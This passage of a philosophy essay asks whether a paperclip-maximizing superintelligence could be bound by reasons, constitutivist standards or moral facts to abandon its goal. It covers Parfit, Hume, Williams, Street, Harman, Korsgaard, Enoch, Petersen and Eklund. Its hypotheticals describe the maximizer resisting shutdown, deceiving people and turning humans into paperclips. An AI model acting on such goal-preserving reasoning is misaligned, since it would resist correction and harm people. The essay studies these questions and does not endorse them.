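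Wanting paperclips may not be irrational either. Parfit borrowed from Thomas Nagel the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, simply because he likes the idea. Parfit called this an excellent whim. Someone might like the idea of a moon covered in paperclips too. If so, we should criticize the maximizer for what it ignores rather than for what it wants. Parfit also held that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. If other people's agony is worth avoiding, Caligula wants something he has reason to avoid, while the maximizer only fails to notice that reason.

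Parfit later held that we have reasons to prevent other people's agony, though they are not always conclusive. If that is true of every agent, the goal of making paperclips whatever agony results is worse than the goal of making them only when nobody suffers for it. It still doesn't follow that preserving ecosystems is better than either, because ecosystems contain a great deal of agony, and a maximizer that killed every animal painlessly would end it. To object to the killing, Parfit would have to appeal to something else, such as his claim that the nature of happiness also gives us reasons.

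An agent can act against a reason without being irrational. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) says that reasons come from the facts, and he treats what it is rational to want as a separate question. A walker who has good grounds for thinking a deadly mushroom is edible has a strong reason not to eat it, but he isn't irrational if he does. A maximizer that couldn't grasp what agony is like might be in the same position, but one that understood agony perfectly and was still unmoved would be more like the man who ignores Tuesdays.

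### Hume, Williams and Street

David Hume would have found none of these agents irrational. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. He thought that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and that a desire can't be false because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. He allowed that we may call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work, but he held that strictly the belief is at fault.

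Parfit replied that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire can therefore be irrational without being false, if it gives us no reason to act. This shows that Hume's argument is incomplete, but not that any desire is irrational. A follower of Hume can agree that we criticize desires, but still ask what that criticism could rest on except other desires.

Bernard Williams developed the challenge in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams denies that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, so he doesn't think reasons simply follow from whatever people want at the moment. But he does think a person must be able to reach them by sound deliberation from his existing motives, which for Williams include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as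 well as desires. He calls these internal reasons. An external reason would apply to someone whatever his motives were.

Williams illustrates external reasons with Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams asks what the family could be claiming beyond that they want him to enlist. As Kogelmann summarizes the argument, a reason must be capable of explaining what an agent does, and external reasons can't do that. If Owen came to believe his family and enlisted, his new belief would explain why. Williams then asks how Owen could reach that belief by reasoning correctly. If he reasoned from motives he already had, the reason would be internal. If he had no such motives, Williams can't see what the reasoning would start from.

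A realist can answer that the agony of the man by the machine could explain why an agent spared him, provided that the agent was responding properly to reasons. The realist's complaint is that the maximizer doesn't respond properly. Williams would ask what "properly" adds. He thought we could still call someone cruel or selfish, or say that things would be nicer if he were different, and he saw no need to add that the person has a reason he can't reach by deliberating from his existing motives. His argument is strongest against the hope that somebody could reason the maximizer out of its goal. It is weaker as a proof that the maximizer has no reason to give up that goal, because it assumes that an agent has only the reasons it can reach from its existing motives.

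Street's theory, Humean constructivism, builds on the same idea. It holds that an agent has reason to do whatever follows from its own values together with the facts. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the theory's appeal before raising five objections to it. The theory is meant to make no substantive assumptions about what is valuable, but it still allows an agent to be mistaken about what it has reason to do, as a paperclip maximizer that hoards staples is. According to Walden, however, Street denies that practical reasoning as such commits anyone to substantive moral conclusions. The values an agent happens to start with determine the content of its reasons.

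She therefore accepts that the coherent Caligula has good reason to torture people. According to a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her defence is to separate moral reasons from reasons overall. She suggests that we feel sure Caligula has a reason not to torture because we are thinking of strictly moral reasons, which may differ from what he has most reason to do. This distinction lets her call the torture immoral, but it won't satisfy anyone who is sure that the victim's suffering counts against the torture in every sense, for Caligula as much as for the rest of us.

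### Making sense of the man who ignores Tuesdays

Street also argues that the man indifferent to Tuesdays seems irrational largely because Parfit says so little about him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), an essay on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes the details she adds.

If the man's attitude changes at midnight, as in Parfit's version, then on Monday he tries to ensure that he has the operation on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he struggles to get out of it. It is almost as if another agent took over his body once a week, so Monday's choice looks more like cruelty to someone else than a foolish decision about his own life.

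Street therefore considers a man, Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays as well. His psychology changes in a weekly cycle, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but with the calm detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He knows this in advance, so he books his operations for Tuesdays. Indy is strange, but he no longer seems irrational, since most of us would do the same if we had a day like that.

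But Indy differs from the man Parfit described, who cares about pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His preference depends on how the pain feels, not on the name of the day. On Parfit's account of pain, a sensation that Indy doesn't dislike isn't bad, so he may be choosing the lesser evil.

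The essay proposes a test that separates the two. A machine will give Indy either the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he would otherwise detach himself from the suffering on Tuesday, the machine will convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he suffers fully. Someone who is really indifferent to Tuesdays will choose Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering after all and was never a counterexample to Parfit. If he chooses Tuesday, he can no longer use his detachment as the excuse that made him look sensible.

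So filling in the case does change it. Street can still say that a man who passed the test would be so unlike anyone we have met that our reactions to him are a poor guide. This objection has some force, since it is hard to imagine his choice without also imagining his regret. But we can usually judge what a person does without having met anyone like him. The test also doesn't weaken Sobel's reply, because the machine ensures that the man will hate what he feels.

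No similar story makes Caligula or the maximizer more acceptable. We can explain how Caligula came to love suffering, or how an engineer's error produced a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, but neither explanation reduces the victims' suffering.

### Enemies who do nothing wrong

Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) considers agents more like the maximizer, intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern at all for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman says that we would resist them and think of them as dreadful enemies, but that it would be odd to say they ought not to injure us or that it would be wrong of them to attack.

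Harman's explanation depends on what he calls inner judgments, such as "he ought not to do that" or "it was wrong of her". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), he holds that such a judgment implies that the person has motivating reasons to act differently. He thinks people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others about what to do. The visitors have made no agreement with us, and human suffering doesn't motivate them.

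One of Harman's human examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up honouring the members of his gang and despising everyone else. His next assignment is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Moral argument would only amuse the employee, so Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt.

Harman allows us to call the visitors terrible and their victory a disaster, and to say that there ought to be less suffering in the world. He rules out only judgments that imply that the visitors themselves have a reason to stop.

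He is right that these are different judgments. A worm that blinds children is bad, but it has no reason to do anything else. A woman with a severe allergy to horses may have an excellent reason to give up her ambition to be a jockey, although there is nothing bad about being one. Similarly, a conservationist could hold that making paperclips is a much worse goal than preserving ecosystems and admit that the maximizer has no reason to drop it. She would have a standard for judging the goal bad but, in the sense used here, no authority over the agent.

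Harman's claim about how "ought" works is more doubtful. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that he must treat many ordinary moral judgments as misuses of moral language. Most people would say without hesitation that Ortcutt's killer ought not to have killed him. A true statement may also sound odd because there is no point in saying it. A negotiator trying to free a hostage won't bother telling the kidnappers that kidnapping is wrong, but the hostage's mother can truthfully tell a neighbour that it is.

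Harman thought that "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounded odd, and he considered whether the crime was too great for such mild words. But he found nothing odd in saying that it was wrong of Stalin to order his purges, which were also crimes on an enormous scale. He thought the difference was that we can imagine Stalin giving some weight to moral considerations. Many readers won't hear the difference, or will find both sentences too mild.

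Harman later described using a similar case to test whether his students are intuitively relativists. Martians land who are invulnerable to our weapons, don't care about us and have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming us. Asked whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us, some students say no. But a realist would reject the description, because she thinks our suffering gives the Martians a reason to refrain even if they don't care about it. Students who answer no may only be drawing a conclusion from what Harman told them to suppose.

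### Learning morality as one learns mathematics

Some moral realists have recently argued that a very intelligent machine would discover for itself that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. To take over the world, it would need to know calculus and to know that some things, such as a married bachelor, are impossible. Nobody learns these truths just by looking, so the machine would need to be able to reason about abstract matters. The realists argue that the same ability would lead it to moral truths, including that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that if it were fully rational it would act accordingly.

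These realists admit that we can imagine a brilliant machine that never does this. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who denies evolution, but we don't expect to meet many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed a similar doubt in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). The maximizer would supposedly master moral philosophy to deceive us, yet never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson allows that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

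Parfit's case supports this argument less than its defenders suppose. The man who ignores Tuesdays doesn't lack intelligence, and no calculation would show him his mistake. Parfit said it was hard to predict whether people who knew the facts and thought clearly would always be free of irrational desires. The suggestion that they would is trivial if "thinking clearly" simply means not having such desires.

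Other realists deny that intelligence is enough to find moral truths. Reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets and nothing to show which one is true. An agent that starts with human concerns might end up close to the truth, while one that starts with the goal of making paperclips might only come to pursue that goal more consistently.

Mathematical errors also tend to reduce the number of paperclips the maximizer makes. If it gets its calculus wrong, its factories will fall down. But it can be wrong about whether agony matters and still make just as many paperclips. It does need to predict what people who think agony matters will do, because they may try to switch it off, but it can do that without deciding whether they are right. Even if it learned the truth, it would still have to act on it, which is the last condition of the Moral Realism Tall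 Order.

Anti-realists go further and question whether humans have discovered any such truths. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives a well-known version of this argument. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than those who didn't, and animals that avoided injury outlived those that were indifferent to it. If some moral truths are independent of what anyone values, realists have to explain how these pressures relate to those truths.

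A moral realist may say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the moral truth. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to that truth. Or she may say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation, that caring for children and avoiding injury helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not such behaviour was really valuable. These are called evolutionary debunking arguments. If they work, we should expect to feel certain that everyone has a reason to avoid agony even if nobody has one.

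Realists reply that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we have since used on subjects, such as calculus, that made no difference to our ancestors' survival or reproduction. They add that if evolution discredits moral beliefs, it should discredit mathematical ones too.

Richard Joyce tried to separate mathematics from morality in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Suppose that three lions are chasing you, two give up, and you conclude it is safe to slow down. To explain why this way of counting would not have survived, we have to assume that one lion is left, so the explanation relies on arithmetic being true. To explain why people love their children, we don't have to assume that children are worth loving. Justin Clarke-Doane objected in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that the danger comes from the remaining lion, not from any fact about numbers, and that we can describe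 the lion without mentioning numbers. If he is right, a realist about mathematics has the same problem as a realist about morality, and neither can use the other's success as a defence.

The debunking argument is also less of a threat to realists who believe that goodness is a natural property, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, because they can easily explain why evolution would make animals pursue it. And the argument shows only that our confidence that agony gives us reasons may be poor evidence, not that agony gives us no reasons. The fact that current AI systems can write sensibly about ethics isn't independent evidence, because they learned to do so from people with the same evolutionary history as ours.

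### What each side must accept about the maximizer

If Parfit is right, the maximizer can be seriously mistaken and never learn it from experience, because its predictions come true and the paperclips pile up. Parfit must accept that good reasons can apply to an agent that will never act on them, and that telling the agent about them may be useless.

If what matters doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, we might be the ones who are mistaken without knowing it. Perhaps paperclips are what matters, and the maximizer is lucky enough to care about them. Parfit would say this is as impossible as 1 + 1 equaling 3. His answer is consistent, but it depends on the same confidence about agony that Street's argument gives us reason to doubt.

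Hume's followers avoid this worry because they think there is nothing here for the maximizer to be right or wrong about. But if it can get one more paperclip by leaving a child in agony, they must say that it has a reason to do so and no reason not to, unless sparing the child would save more paperclips elsewhere. They can still hate the result and fight to prevent it. They must also say the same of a human who came to share the maximizer's values, perhaps after taking a drug. Even if she had every reason to refuse the drug beforehand, she would have no reason to want her old values back after taking it.

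## The agent who declines to be an agent: standards drawn from agency itself

A chess player who leaves her queen where her opponent can take it and lose nothing in return has usually made a mistake, and we can say so without a theory of value. Playing chess involves trying to checkmate the opponent, so anyone who plays has taken on the aim that makes her moves good or bad. Someone who pushes the pieces around because he likes the sound they make isn't playing chess, so that standard doesn't apply to him.

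Constitutivists think that acting, unlike sneezing or falling downstairs, has an aim or rule of its own that binds every agent, whatever else the agent wants. The paperclip maximizer plans and acts, so if they are right, it would be bound too. Being an agent would make the standard apply, as being in France makes French law apply to a driver. According to Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, constitutivists have to show both that rational and moral norms follow from the nature of agency and that we can't avoid being agents in the way a driver can avoid France.

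### From acting for a reason to valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known version of constitutivism in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Korsgaard starts from a difference between people and other animals. An animal's desires simply move it, she thinks, whereas a person can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. Her argument then goes roughly as follows:

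1. A person who has stepped back from a desire needs a reason before she can act on it, and she has one if she endorses the desire on reflection.
2. To endorse some desires and reject others, she needs a conception of who she is that makes her life seem worth living, such as being a doctor or somebody's friend. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. She needs a practical identity because she is human, and human beings cannot act without reasons.
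4. So if she is to have any reasons at all, she must value her own humanity.
5. Other people can give her reasons as directly as she can give them to herself, so she must value their humanity too.

"Humanity" here means the capacity to choose one's ends by reflection, so in principle a machine could have it.

Korsgaard says that consistency isn't enough to justify the last step. If my humanity turns my desires into reasons for me, then to be consistent I must admit that your humanity turns your desires into reasons for you. But two people bidding for the same house can each admit that about the other and go on bidding.

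She argues instead that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. If you call my name in the street, I can walk on, but I will be ignoring you and will probably feel I owe you an excuse. If I am tormenting you and you ask how I would like it, I realize that I would resent it and would think my tormentor had an obligation to stop. I would think so simply because I am a person, and since you are a person too, I have the same obligation to you.

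In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard put more emphasis on what makes someone a single agent. If a person always followed her strongest impulse, her acting would be no different from an impulse winning out inside her. She becomes the author of her actions by acting on principles. On this view, a bad action is defective as an action, in the way that a house that lets in the rain is defective as a house.

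One such principle is Kant's categorical imperative, which in Korsgaard's version requires an agent to act only on principles it could will to be laws. The maximizer passes this test. A man who borrows money on false promises depends on other people keeping theirs, but the maximizer would be glad if everyone turned whatever they could reach into paperclips. Korsgaard admits that the categorical imperative does not lead to morality by itself. Morality requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together, and the maximizer's principle would fail that stricter test. She needs the steps in her argument about humanity to show that an agent must accept it.

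### Where the maximizer could stop

The maximizer might never take the first step, which is to ask whether wanting paperclips is a reason to make them. It can examine its own goal, as it did when the question of ecosystems came up, but it did so only to work out how many paperclips would result, and it could do that without asking about reasons. Korsgaard might say that the maximizer is then like nonhuman animals, whose desires are their will, although it can do mathematics that they can't.

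If the maximizer does need a practical identity, "maker of paperclips" would serve, though it would give up that identity at once if doing so produced enough paperclips.

The step from having an identity to valuing one's humanity is harder to assess. Following Kant, Korsgaard argues that things are important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. Her critics have asked why the condition of all value should itself be valuable. A concert requires air, for example, but the air is not what the audience values. Korsgaard (2021) answers in *Valuing Our Humanity* that valuing a person just means treating what matters to her as worth pursuing. We each pursue things simply because they matter to us, so we each already value ourselves.

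The idea that things are worth pursuing only because we want them is plausible for someone ordering the ice cream she likes, but less plausible for the things people care about most. If the father of a sick boy were offered a pill that would make him stop caring about his son and care instead about crosswords, which he would find much easier to complete, he would refuse it because he thinks the boy matters. If the boy's recovery were worth pursuing only because the father wanted it, he should at least consider the pill. The maximizer would likewise refuse a pill that made it want staples, because taking it would mean fewer paperclips. It need not think that its own interests give anything its worth.

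Korsgaard could reply that the father and the maximizer both have the wrong theory of value. But a wrong theory about why paperclips matter would not stop the maximizer from making them. Korsgaard claims, as Kerstein (2001) puts it, that people who do not take humanity to be valuable condemn themselves to having no reason to do anything. That would alarm most people, but the maximizer could accept it and carry on, provided that it can act without believing that it has a reason.

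The maximizer could also reject the argument at the step that extends it to other people's humanity. Korsgaard says that the question "How would you like it?" never really fails to reach a listener, because nobody can hear a language she knows as mere noise. But a listener can understand a reason without sharing it. A good chess player understands why her opponent makes each move, and uses that understanding to beat him. If someone asked the maximizer how it would like to be taken apart, it could truthfully answer that there would be fewer paperclips. It would try to prevent being taken apart, but it need not resent the attempt or think that anyone had an obligation to stop.

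Even if every step held, the argument would not clearly favour ecosystems over paperclips. Korsgaard now argues that we must value all sentient beings as ends in themselves. That would forbid the maximizer to kill people or deer for their iron, but it would not protect a marsh for its own sake, because a marsh is not sentient. A maximizer that harmed no person or animal would comply, while a conservationist who shot deer to save young trees might not. The argument limits what an agent may do in pursuit of a goal, and making paperclips and preserving ecosystems could both fit within those limits.

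### An agent that makes sense to itself

J. David Velleman has a less demanding theory. In an example from his *Practical Reflection* (1989), you are walking up Fifth Avenue when you realize you have no idea why, so you stop. Velleman takes this to show that action aims at self-understanding, just as belief aims at truth, and that we tend to do what we can make sense of ourselves doing.

According to Clark, Velleman's strategy is to explain first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. The support is looser than in Korsgaard's theory. People who live together understand themselves more easily if they also understand each other. This encourages them to settle on shared ways of living that tend to become more moral, but it does not guarantee that outcome.

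The maximizer does extremely well by this standard. It can explain everything it does, including melting down a bridge, by saying that it expects to make more paperclips as a result. Few people can explain their own behaviour so consistently. If it gave up paperclips for ecosystems without expecting more paperclips as a result, it would find its own behaviour baffling, so the standard seems to favour keeping its goal. Other people might encourage it to behave in ways that they could share, but it could escape their influence by turning them into paperclips.

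Velleman's theory also fits awkwardly with the definition of the maximizer. If all action aims at self-understanding, the maximizer seems either not to be acting or to have an aim besides paperclips. Velleman can respond that this aim operates below the level of the agent's own deliberation, which, as Ferrero notes, was his view for many years. The maximizer could then have the aim without valuing it, as people have a sense of balance. But an agent whose goal was to preserve ecosystems would have the same aim.

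### The shmagent

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objected to all theories of this kind. The rules of chess govern how people play, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. Similarly, Enoch imagines a being that accepts it may not count as an agent without aiming at whatever agents must aim at, but asks "why should I be an agent?" It is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim. Constitutivists must give it a reason to become an agent, and they can't get that reason from the aim, since the shmagent doesn't have it.

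Ferrero replies that agency differs from a game like chess, because people who take up chess, give it up or wonder whether to start again are acting the whole time. Likewise, someone who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is asking for and weighing reasons, which is what agents do. She can stop being an agent by falling asleep or killing herself, but she is still an agent while she considers suicide. Something wholly indifferent to reasons could exist, but it couldn't raise an objection. If it happened to utter the words of one, Ferrero says, it would be like a parrot taught to recite a "shmagency mantra".

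Enoch suggested that a being that cannot leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aim. An adult who lets a child win at chess similarly makes legal moves without trying to checkmate. Ferrero answers that the adult is only pretending to try, and that pretending is itself something agents do, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch replied that it doesn't matter whether anyone can occupy the shmagent's position. He gives the example of a philosopher who argues, in a paper, that writing papers instead of books corrupts the intellect. She may be inconsistent, but her argument could still be sound, and other people who write papers would have to answer it. Likewise, we can ask whether we have reason to follow the standards of agency even if we can't stop following them while we ask. Being unable to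 avoid doing something doesn't give us a reason to do it, as with an insomniac who can't help lying awake.

A constitutivist could point out that the critic of papers has an argument, whereas the shmagent only asks a question. Ferrero allows agents to ask that question too, and doesn't claim that the answer must be yes. An agent might find that it had no reason to be one, but it would then be in a strange position, because anything it did in response would be another action. Some constitutivists trace the authority of agency's standard to the inescapability of agency. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where that authority comes from, and so have overestimated Enoch's objection. Leffler (2019) agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but thinks the usual reply ignores shmagents who are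 already outside agency and considering whether to enter.

Ferrero seems right that nobody can demand a reason while rejecting reasons altogether. This helps less with the maximizer, which isn't demanding anything. The maximizer also gives us a basis for expecting a shmagent to behave much like an agent, which Ferrero says we lack. It will gather resources, answer questions and keep its promises when that is useful, since these things serve almost any goal. It could pass for an agent for centuries without caring about self-constitution.

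A constitutivist could respond by refusing to call the maximizer an agent. But then standards drawn from agency no longer apply to it, just as a man who overturned the chessboard can't have lost the game if he wasn't playing. Or the constitutivist could adopt a thinner idea of agency that covers anything able to pursue a goal intelligently. The maximizer has to be an agent in that sense to keep making paperclips, but it can meet every standard that comes with such agency. Ferrero's defence does not settle this, because he deliberately leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive norms from agency.

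### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries a different route to ethics. He accepts that Gibbard's coherent Caligula gives reason to doubt that coherence alone would make an agent moral, so he adds some facts about what an intelligent machine would have to believe. He argues that the maximizer can keep its goal and only has to work out what that goal is.

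The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify what counts as a paperclip. It could include staples, clips in a computer simulation, or clips only 20 nanometres long, which could never hold anything we would call paper. Petersen's most important case is an ordinary clip that nobody can ever use, because the maximizer has already turned the paper and the people into more clips. If only useful clips count, the maximizer is much less dangerous. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but Petersen thinks there would always be more, so the machine would have to learn its goal.

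It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it revises the goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to be its real final goal, as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen thinks coherence offers a way out, because it can guide the revision but is too formal to be a goal itself. An agent can make a vague goal more precise by fitting it together with its other goals and beliefs, as people seem to do when they try to decide what a happy life would be. For the maximizer, coherence would rule out a goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres.

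But coherence doesn't determine which it should choose. A maximizer that counts every clip-shaped piece of steel has a coherent goal, and so does one that counts only clips somebody could use.

Being unsure between the two might not make the maximizer much safer. Petersen discusses a proposal in which a machine weights each possible utility function by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose turning everything into clips would produce 900 billion, none of them useful, while sparing people and their paper would allow 50 billion useful ones. If p is the probability that useless clips count, the first plan scores 900p and the second scores 50 whether or not they count. The scores are equal when p is 1/18, so on these invented figures the maximizer spares people only if it is more than about 94% sure that useless clips don't count.

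#### From the maximizer's copies to its makers

Petersen's argument therefore depends on why the maximizer would come to care about usefulness. He begins with the idea that a coherent plan needs the agent's later selves to cooperate with it, which is why the man indifferent to Tuesdays seems to work against himself. Software can copy and divide itself, so there may be no fact about which later machine is the one that made the plan. Following Bostrom, Petersen suggests that what matters is a "teleological thread", a series of agents that share a goal.

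Petersen then follows the thread backwards. The maximizer directs its successors towards its goal, and its human designers directed it towards theirs, so it should look to their purposes to learn its own goal. It can easily guess that they wanted clips to hold paper. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, the maximizer will see that she belongs to earlier threads too, and that no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. In the end it looks for a coherent way to respect everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

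The backward step, to the designers' wishes, is the weakest. The maximizer has a reason to care what its successors want, because that affects how many paperclips they will make. Its designers' wishes explain why it exists, but following them need not lead to more paperclips. Knowing why we have a desire doesn't commit us to its original function. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and many of them use contraception anyway.

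Petersen could reply that people already know what they want, whereas the maximizer is still finding out, so its designers' intentions are its best evidence. That reply is good if the maximizer's goal is something like "whatever my designers meant by 'paperclip'". But then the designers made their intentions the standard when they built the machine.

The step from the designers' goals to everyone else's is also doubtful. Some goals clearly belong to one agent rather than another, even if there is no sharp line between them, just as noon is clearly different from midnight without a sharp line between day and night. Coherence also doesn't determine how to weigh conflicting goals. If one neighbour wants a field to be a meadow and another wants a car park, several plans are coherent, including a car park with a flower bed.

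#### A maximizer with an exact definition

Suppose the designers define a paperclip as a piece of a particular steel alloy, 100 millimetres long and 1 millimetre thick, bent into a specified shape to within a tenth of a millimetre. The definition doesn't mention paper. Staples and clips 20 nanometres long don't count, but a clip that nobody will ever use counts as much as any other. The maximizer can apply this definition without working out what its designers wanted clips for.

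Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't apply to an agent with a goal as simple as making paperclips. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to doubt that it could, because an agent clever enough to use so many means might need a more complicated goal. If physics turned out to be so different from what the designers believed that the maximizer had to redefine steel, it could choose whatever was most like the old definition, without considering what anyone wanted the clips for. Petersen estimates a roughly 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical.

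He is estimating which machines we are likely to get. If he is right about most of them, the standard he describes would influence them because it helped to fix goals they had not yet settled. That would not show that a maximizer with a settled goal had any reason to change it.

### How much content acting can supply

Acting seems to bring some standards with it. If the maximizer means to make paperclips, knows that it needs wire, and never tries to find any, it is failing at something it is trying to do. It can't dismiss this criticism as an appeal to someone else's values. It also fails by its own standard if it tries to follow a definition under which the same object both is and isn't a paperclip.

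A machine that meant to save a marsh but never opened the sluice that feeds it would be open to the same criticism. An agent can be inconsistent or choose poor means to its ends whatever its goal is, so these standards don't rank paperclips below ecosystems. To establish that ranking, Korsgaard would have to show that an agent must value the humanity of others, and would then need a further argument to get from people and animals to ecosystems. Petersen would have to show that the maximizer must adopt its makers' purposes, and eventually everyone's.

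## Two communities with rival words for "ought": whether one standard can be privileged

A moral realist may think she never needed constitutivism, because if the world already contains moral facts, she doesn't have to derive authority from the nature of acting. Suppose that it does contain them, that they don't depend on what anyone values, and that one of them is that agents ought to preserve ecosystems rather than turn them into paperclips. Then the maximizer does what it ought not to do, which may seem to settle the question.

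Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, argued in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) that a difficulty remains, and he restates his central case in *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020). He imagines a community that speaks a language very like English. Its members use their word "ought", which Eklund writes as "ought\*", as we use ours, to make up their minds and to criticize each other, but their word applies to different acts. Even if they know exactly what they "ought\*" to do, and do it, they will not be doing what they ought to do in our sense.

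The two peoples on Moral Twin Earth were much like these two communities, but that case was about whether they disagree, while Eklund asks which word to act on. Neither community has missed any facts. We know what agents ought to do, they know what agents ought\* to do, and both sets of facts hold whatever anyone thinks.

### Both verdicts on both words

Suppose the other community consists of paperclip maximizers, who say that an agent "ought-clip" to do whatever leads to the most paperclips. The table shows what each word implies about a marsh in the way of a wire mill, and about the two words themselves.

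| What is being judged | Verdict in our word | Verdict in theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Draining the marsh | Agents ought not to do it | Agents ought-clip to do it |
| Acting on "ought" | Agents ought to do it | Agents ought-clip not to do it |
| Acting on "ought-clip" | Agents ought not to do it | Agents ought-clip to do it |

All six verdicts are true and consistent, because the two columns are about different things. Someone who can't decide between the words may ask which of them we ought to act on. That question uses our word, so its answer is in the middle column. If she asks which of them we ought-clip to act on, the answer is in the right-hand column. The same problem arises if she asks which word we have more reason to use, or which is better or more rational, because the maximizers can have a counterpart for each of these words and for any others she tries. For example, they have reasons-clip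 to act on "ought-clip".

The second and third rows have exceptions, since an ultimatum like the captor's could make our word the recommended one in both columns. That wouldn't privilege our word, because a different threat could make theirs the recommended one in both.

A realist may answer that none of this matters, because we should care about what we ought to do, and the existence of another property that acts can have is no reason to stop. Eklund has some sympathy with this. He defines a word "ought+", which applies to whatever we ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. That property exists, but its existence should worry nobody. Similarly, everyone already agrees that some acts lead to more paperclips than others.

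Eklund thinks "ought\*" differs from "ought+" because "ought\*" has the same normative role as our word, meaning it figures in practical deliberation in the same way. A trader may do whatever is profitable, but she can still ask whether she ought to, so "profitable" is not her word for "ought". For "ought-clip" to be a real rival, the rules of the language must connect it with action. It isn't enough that its speakers happen to like paperclips. A maximizer that concluded "I ought-clip to drain the marsh" and then wondered what to do would have misunderstood its own word. A maximizer working alone might have no such word, but a community of them could.

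Tristram McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* makes the same point with a man he calls Bad Guy. If Bad Guy were following the rules of a horrible game he loves, we could criticize him for playing it. But if his community's word has the same role as our "ought", he can answer every criticism we make with a matching criticism of us, and neither side has to say anything false.

### Ardent realism

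Moral realism as usually defined, which Eklund calls "mere realism", is compatible with everything in the table. He thinks many realists also want it to be true that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting", and he calls them ardent realists.

McPherson objects that this description is a metaphor and that Eklund doesn't name any actual ardent realists. Both objections are fair, but the wish is easy to recognize. A woman who gives up her career to save a marsh doesn't usually think she is only meeting the standard set by the word "ought" she happened to inherit.

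It is harder to say what would satisfy her. Suppose she claims that "ought" picks out a privileged property and "ought-clip" doesn't. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks whether "privileged" is itself a normative word. If it means something like "the one we ought to act on", the maximizers will agree that our property is privileged and add that theirs is privileged-clip. If instead it describes some feature of the property, such as its place in the basic structure of the world, she seems to have changed the subject. If physicists found the curve of a paperclip in the fundamental laws of nature, and nothing about happiness, we would be astonished, but we wouldn't adopt the maximizers' goal. She would also have to defend her choice of feature against someone who proposed a different one, and if she said that hers is the one we ought to care about, she would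 be using "ought" again.

She might say that privilege exists but that nobody can express what it is. Eklund mentions this option for completeness and finds it rather desperate. His own view may be that once we know the facts about what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do, there is nothing else to find out.

Even then, nothing in the table becomes false. "Ought" still has authority, while "ought-clip" has authority-clip. Yudkowsky was in the same position with "better" and "clippier". The table shows that realists are in it too, even if there are moral facts independent of our values.

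### Whether the role of the word fixes what it refers to

Eklund thinks the ardent realist's best hope is to show that there couldn't be a rival word for "ought". Some words, such as "and", seem to allow no rivals. Suppose a community lets you infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". Then "A and B" is true in its language exactly when A and B are both true. Two communities that use a word by those rules can't mean different things by it. Perhaps "ought" is similar, in that the way a word guides action fixes which acts it is true of.

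If so, a community of maximizers could not have the word "ought-clip" as the table describes it. Any word of theirs that played the role of our "ought" would refer to the same thing ours does. When they said that agents "ought" to drain the marsh, they would contradict us, and at least one side would be wrong.

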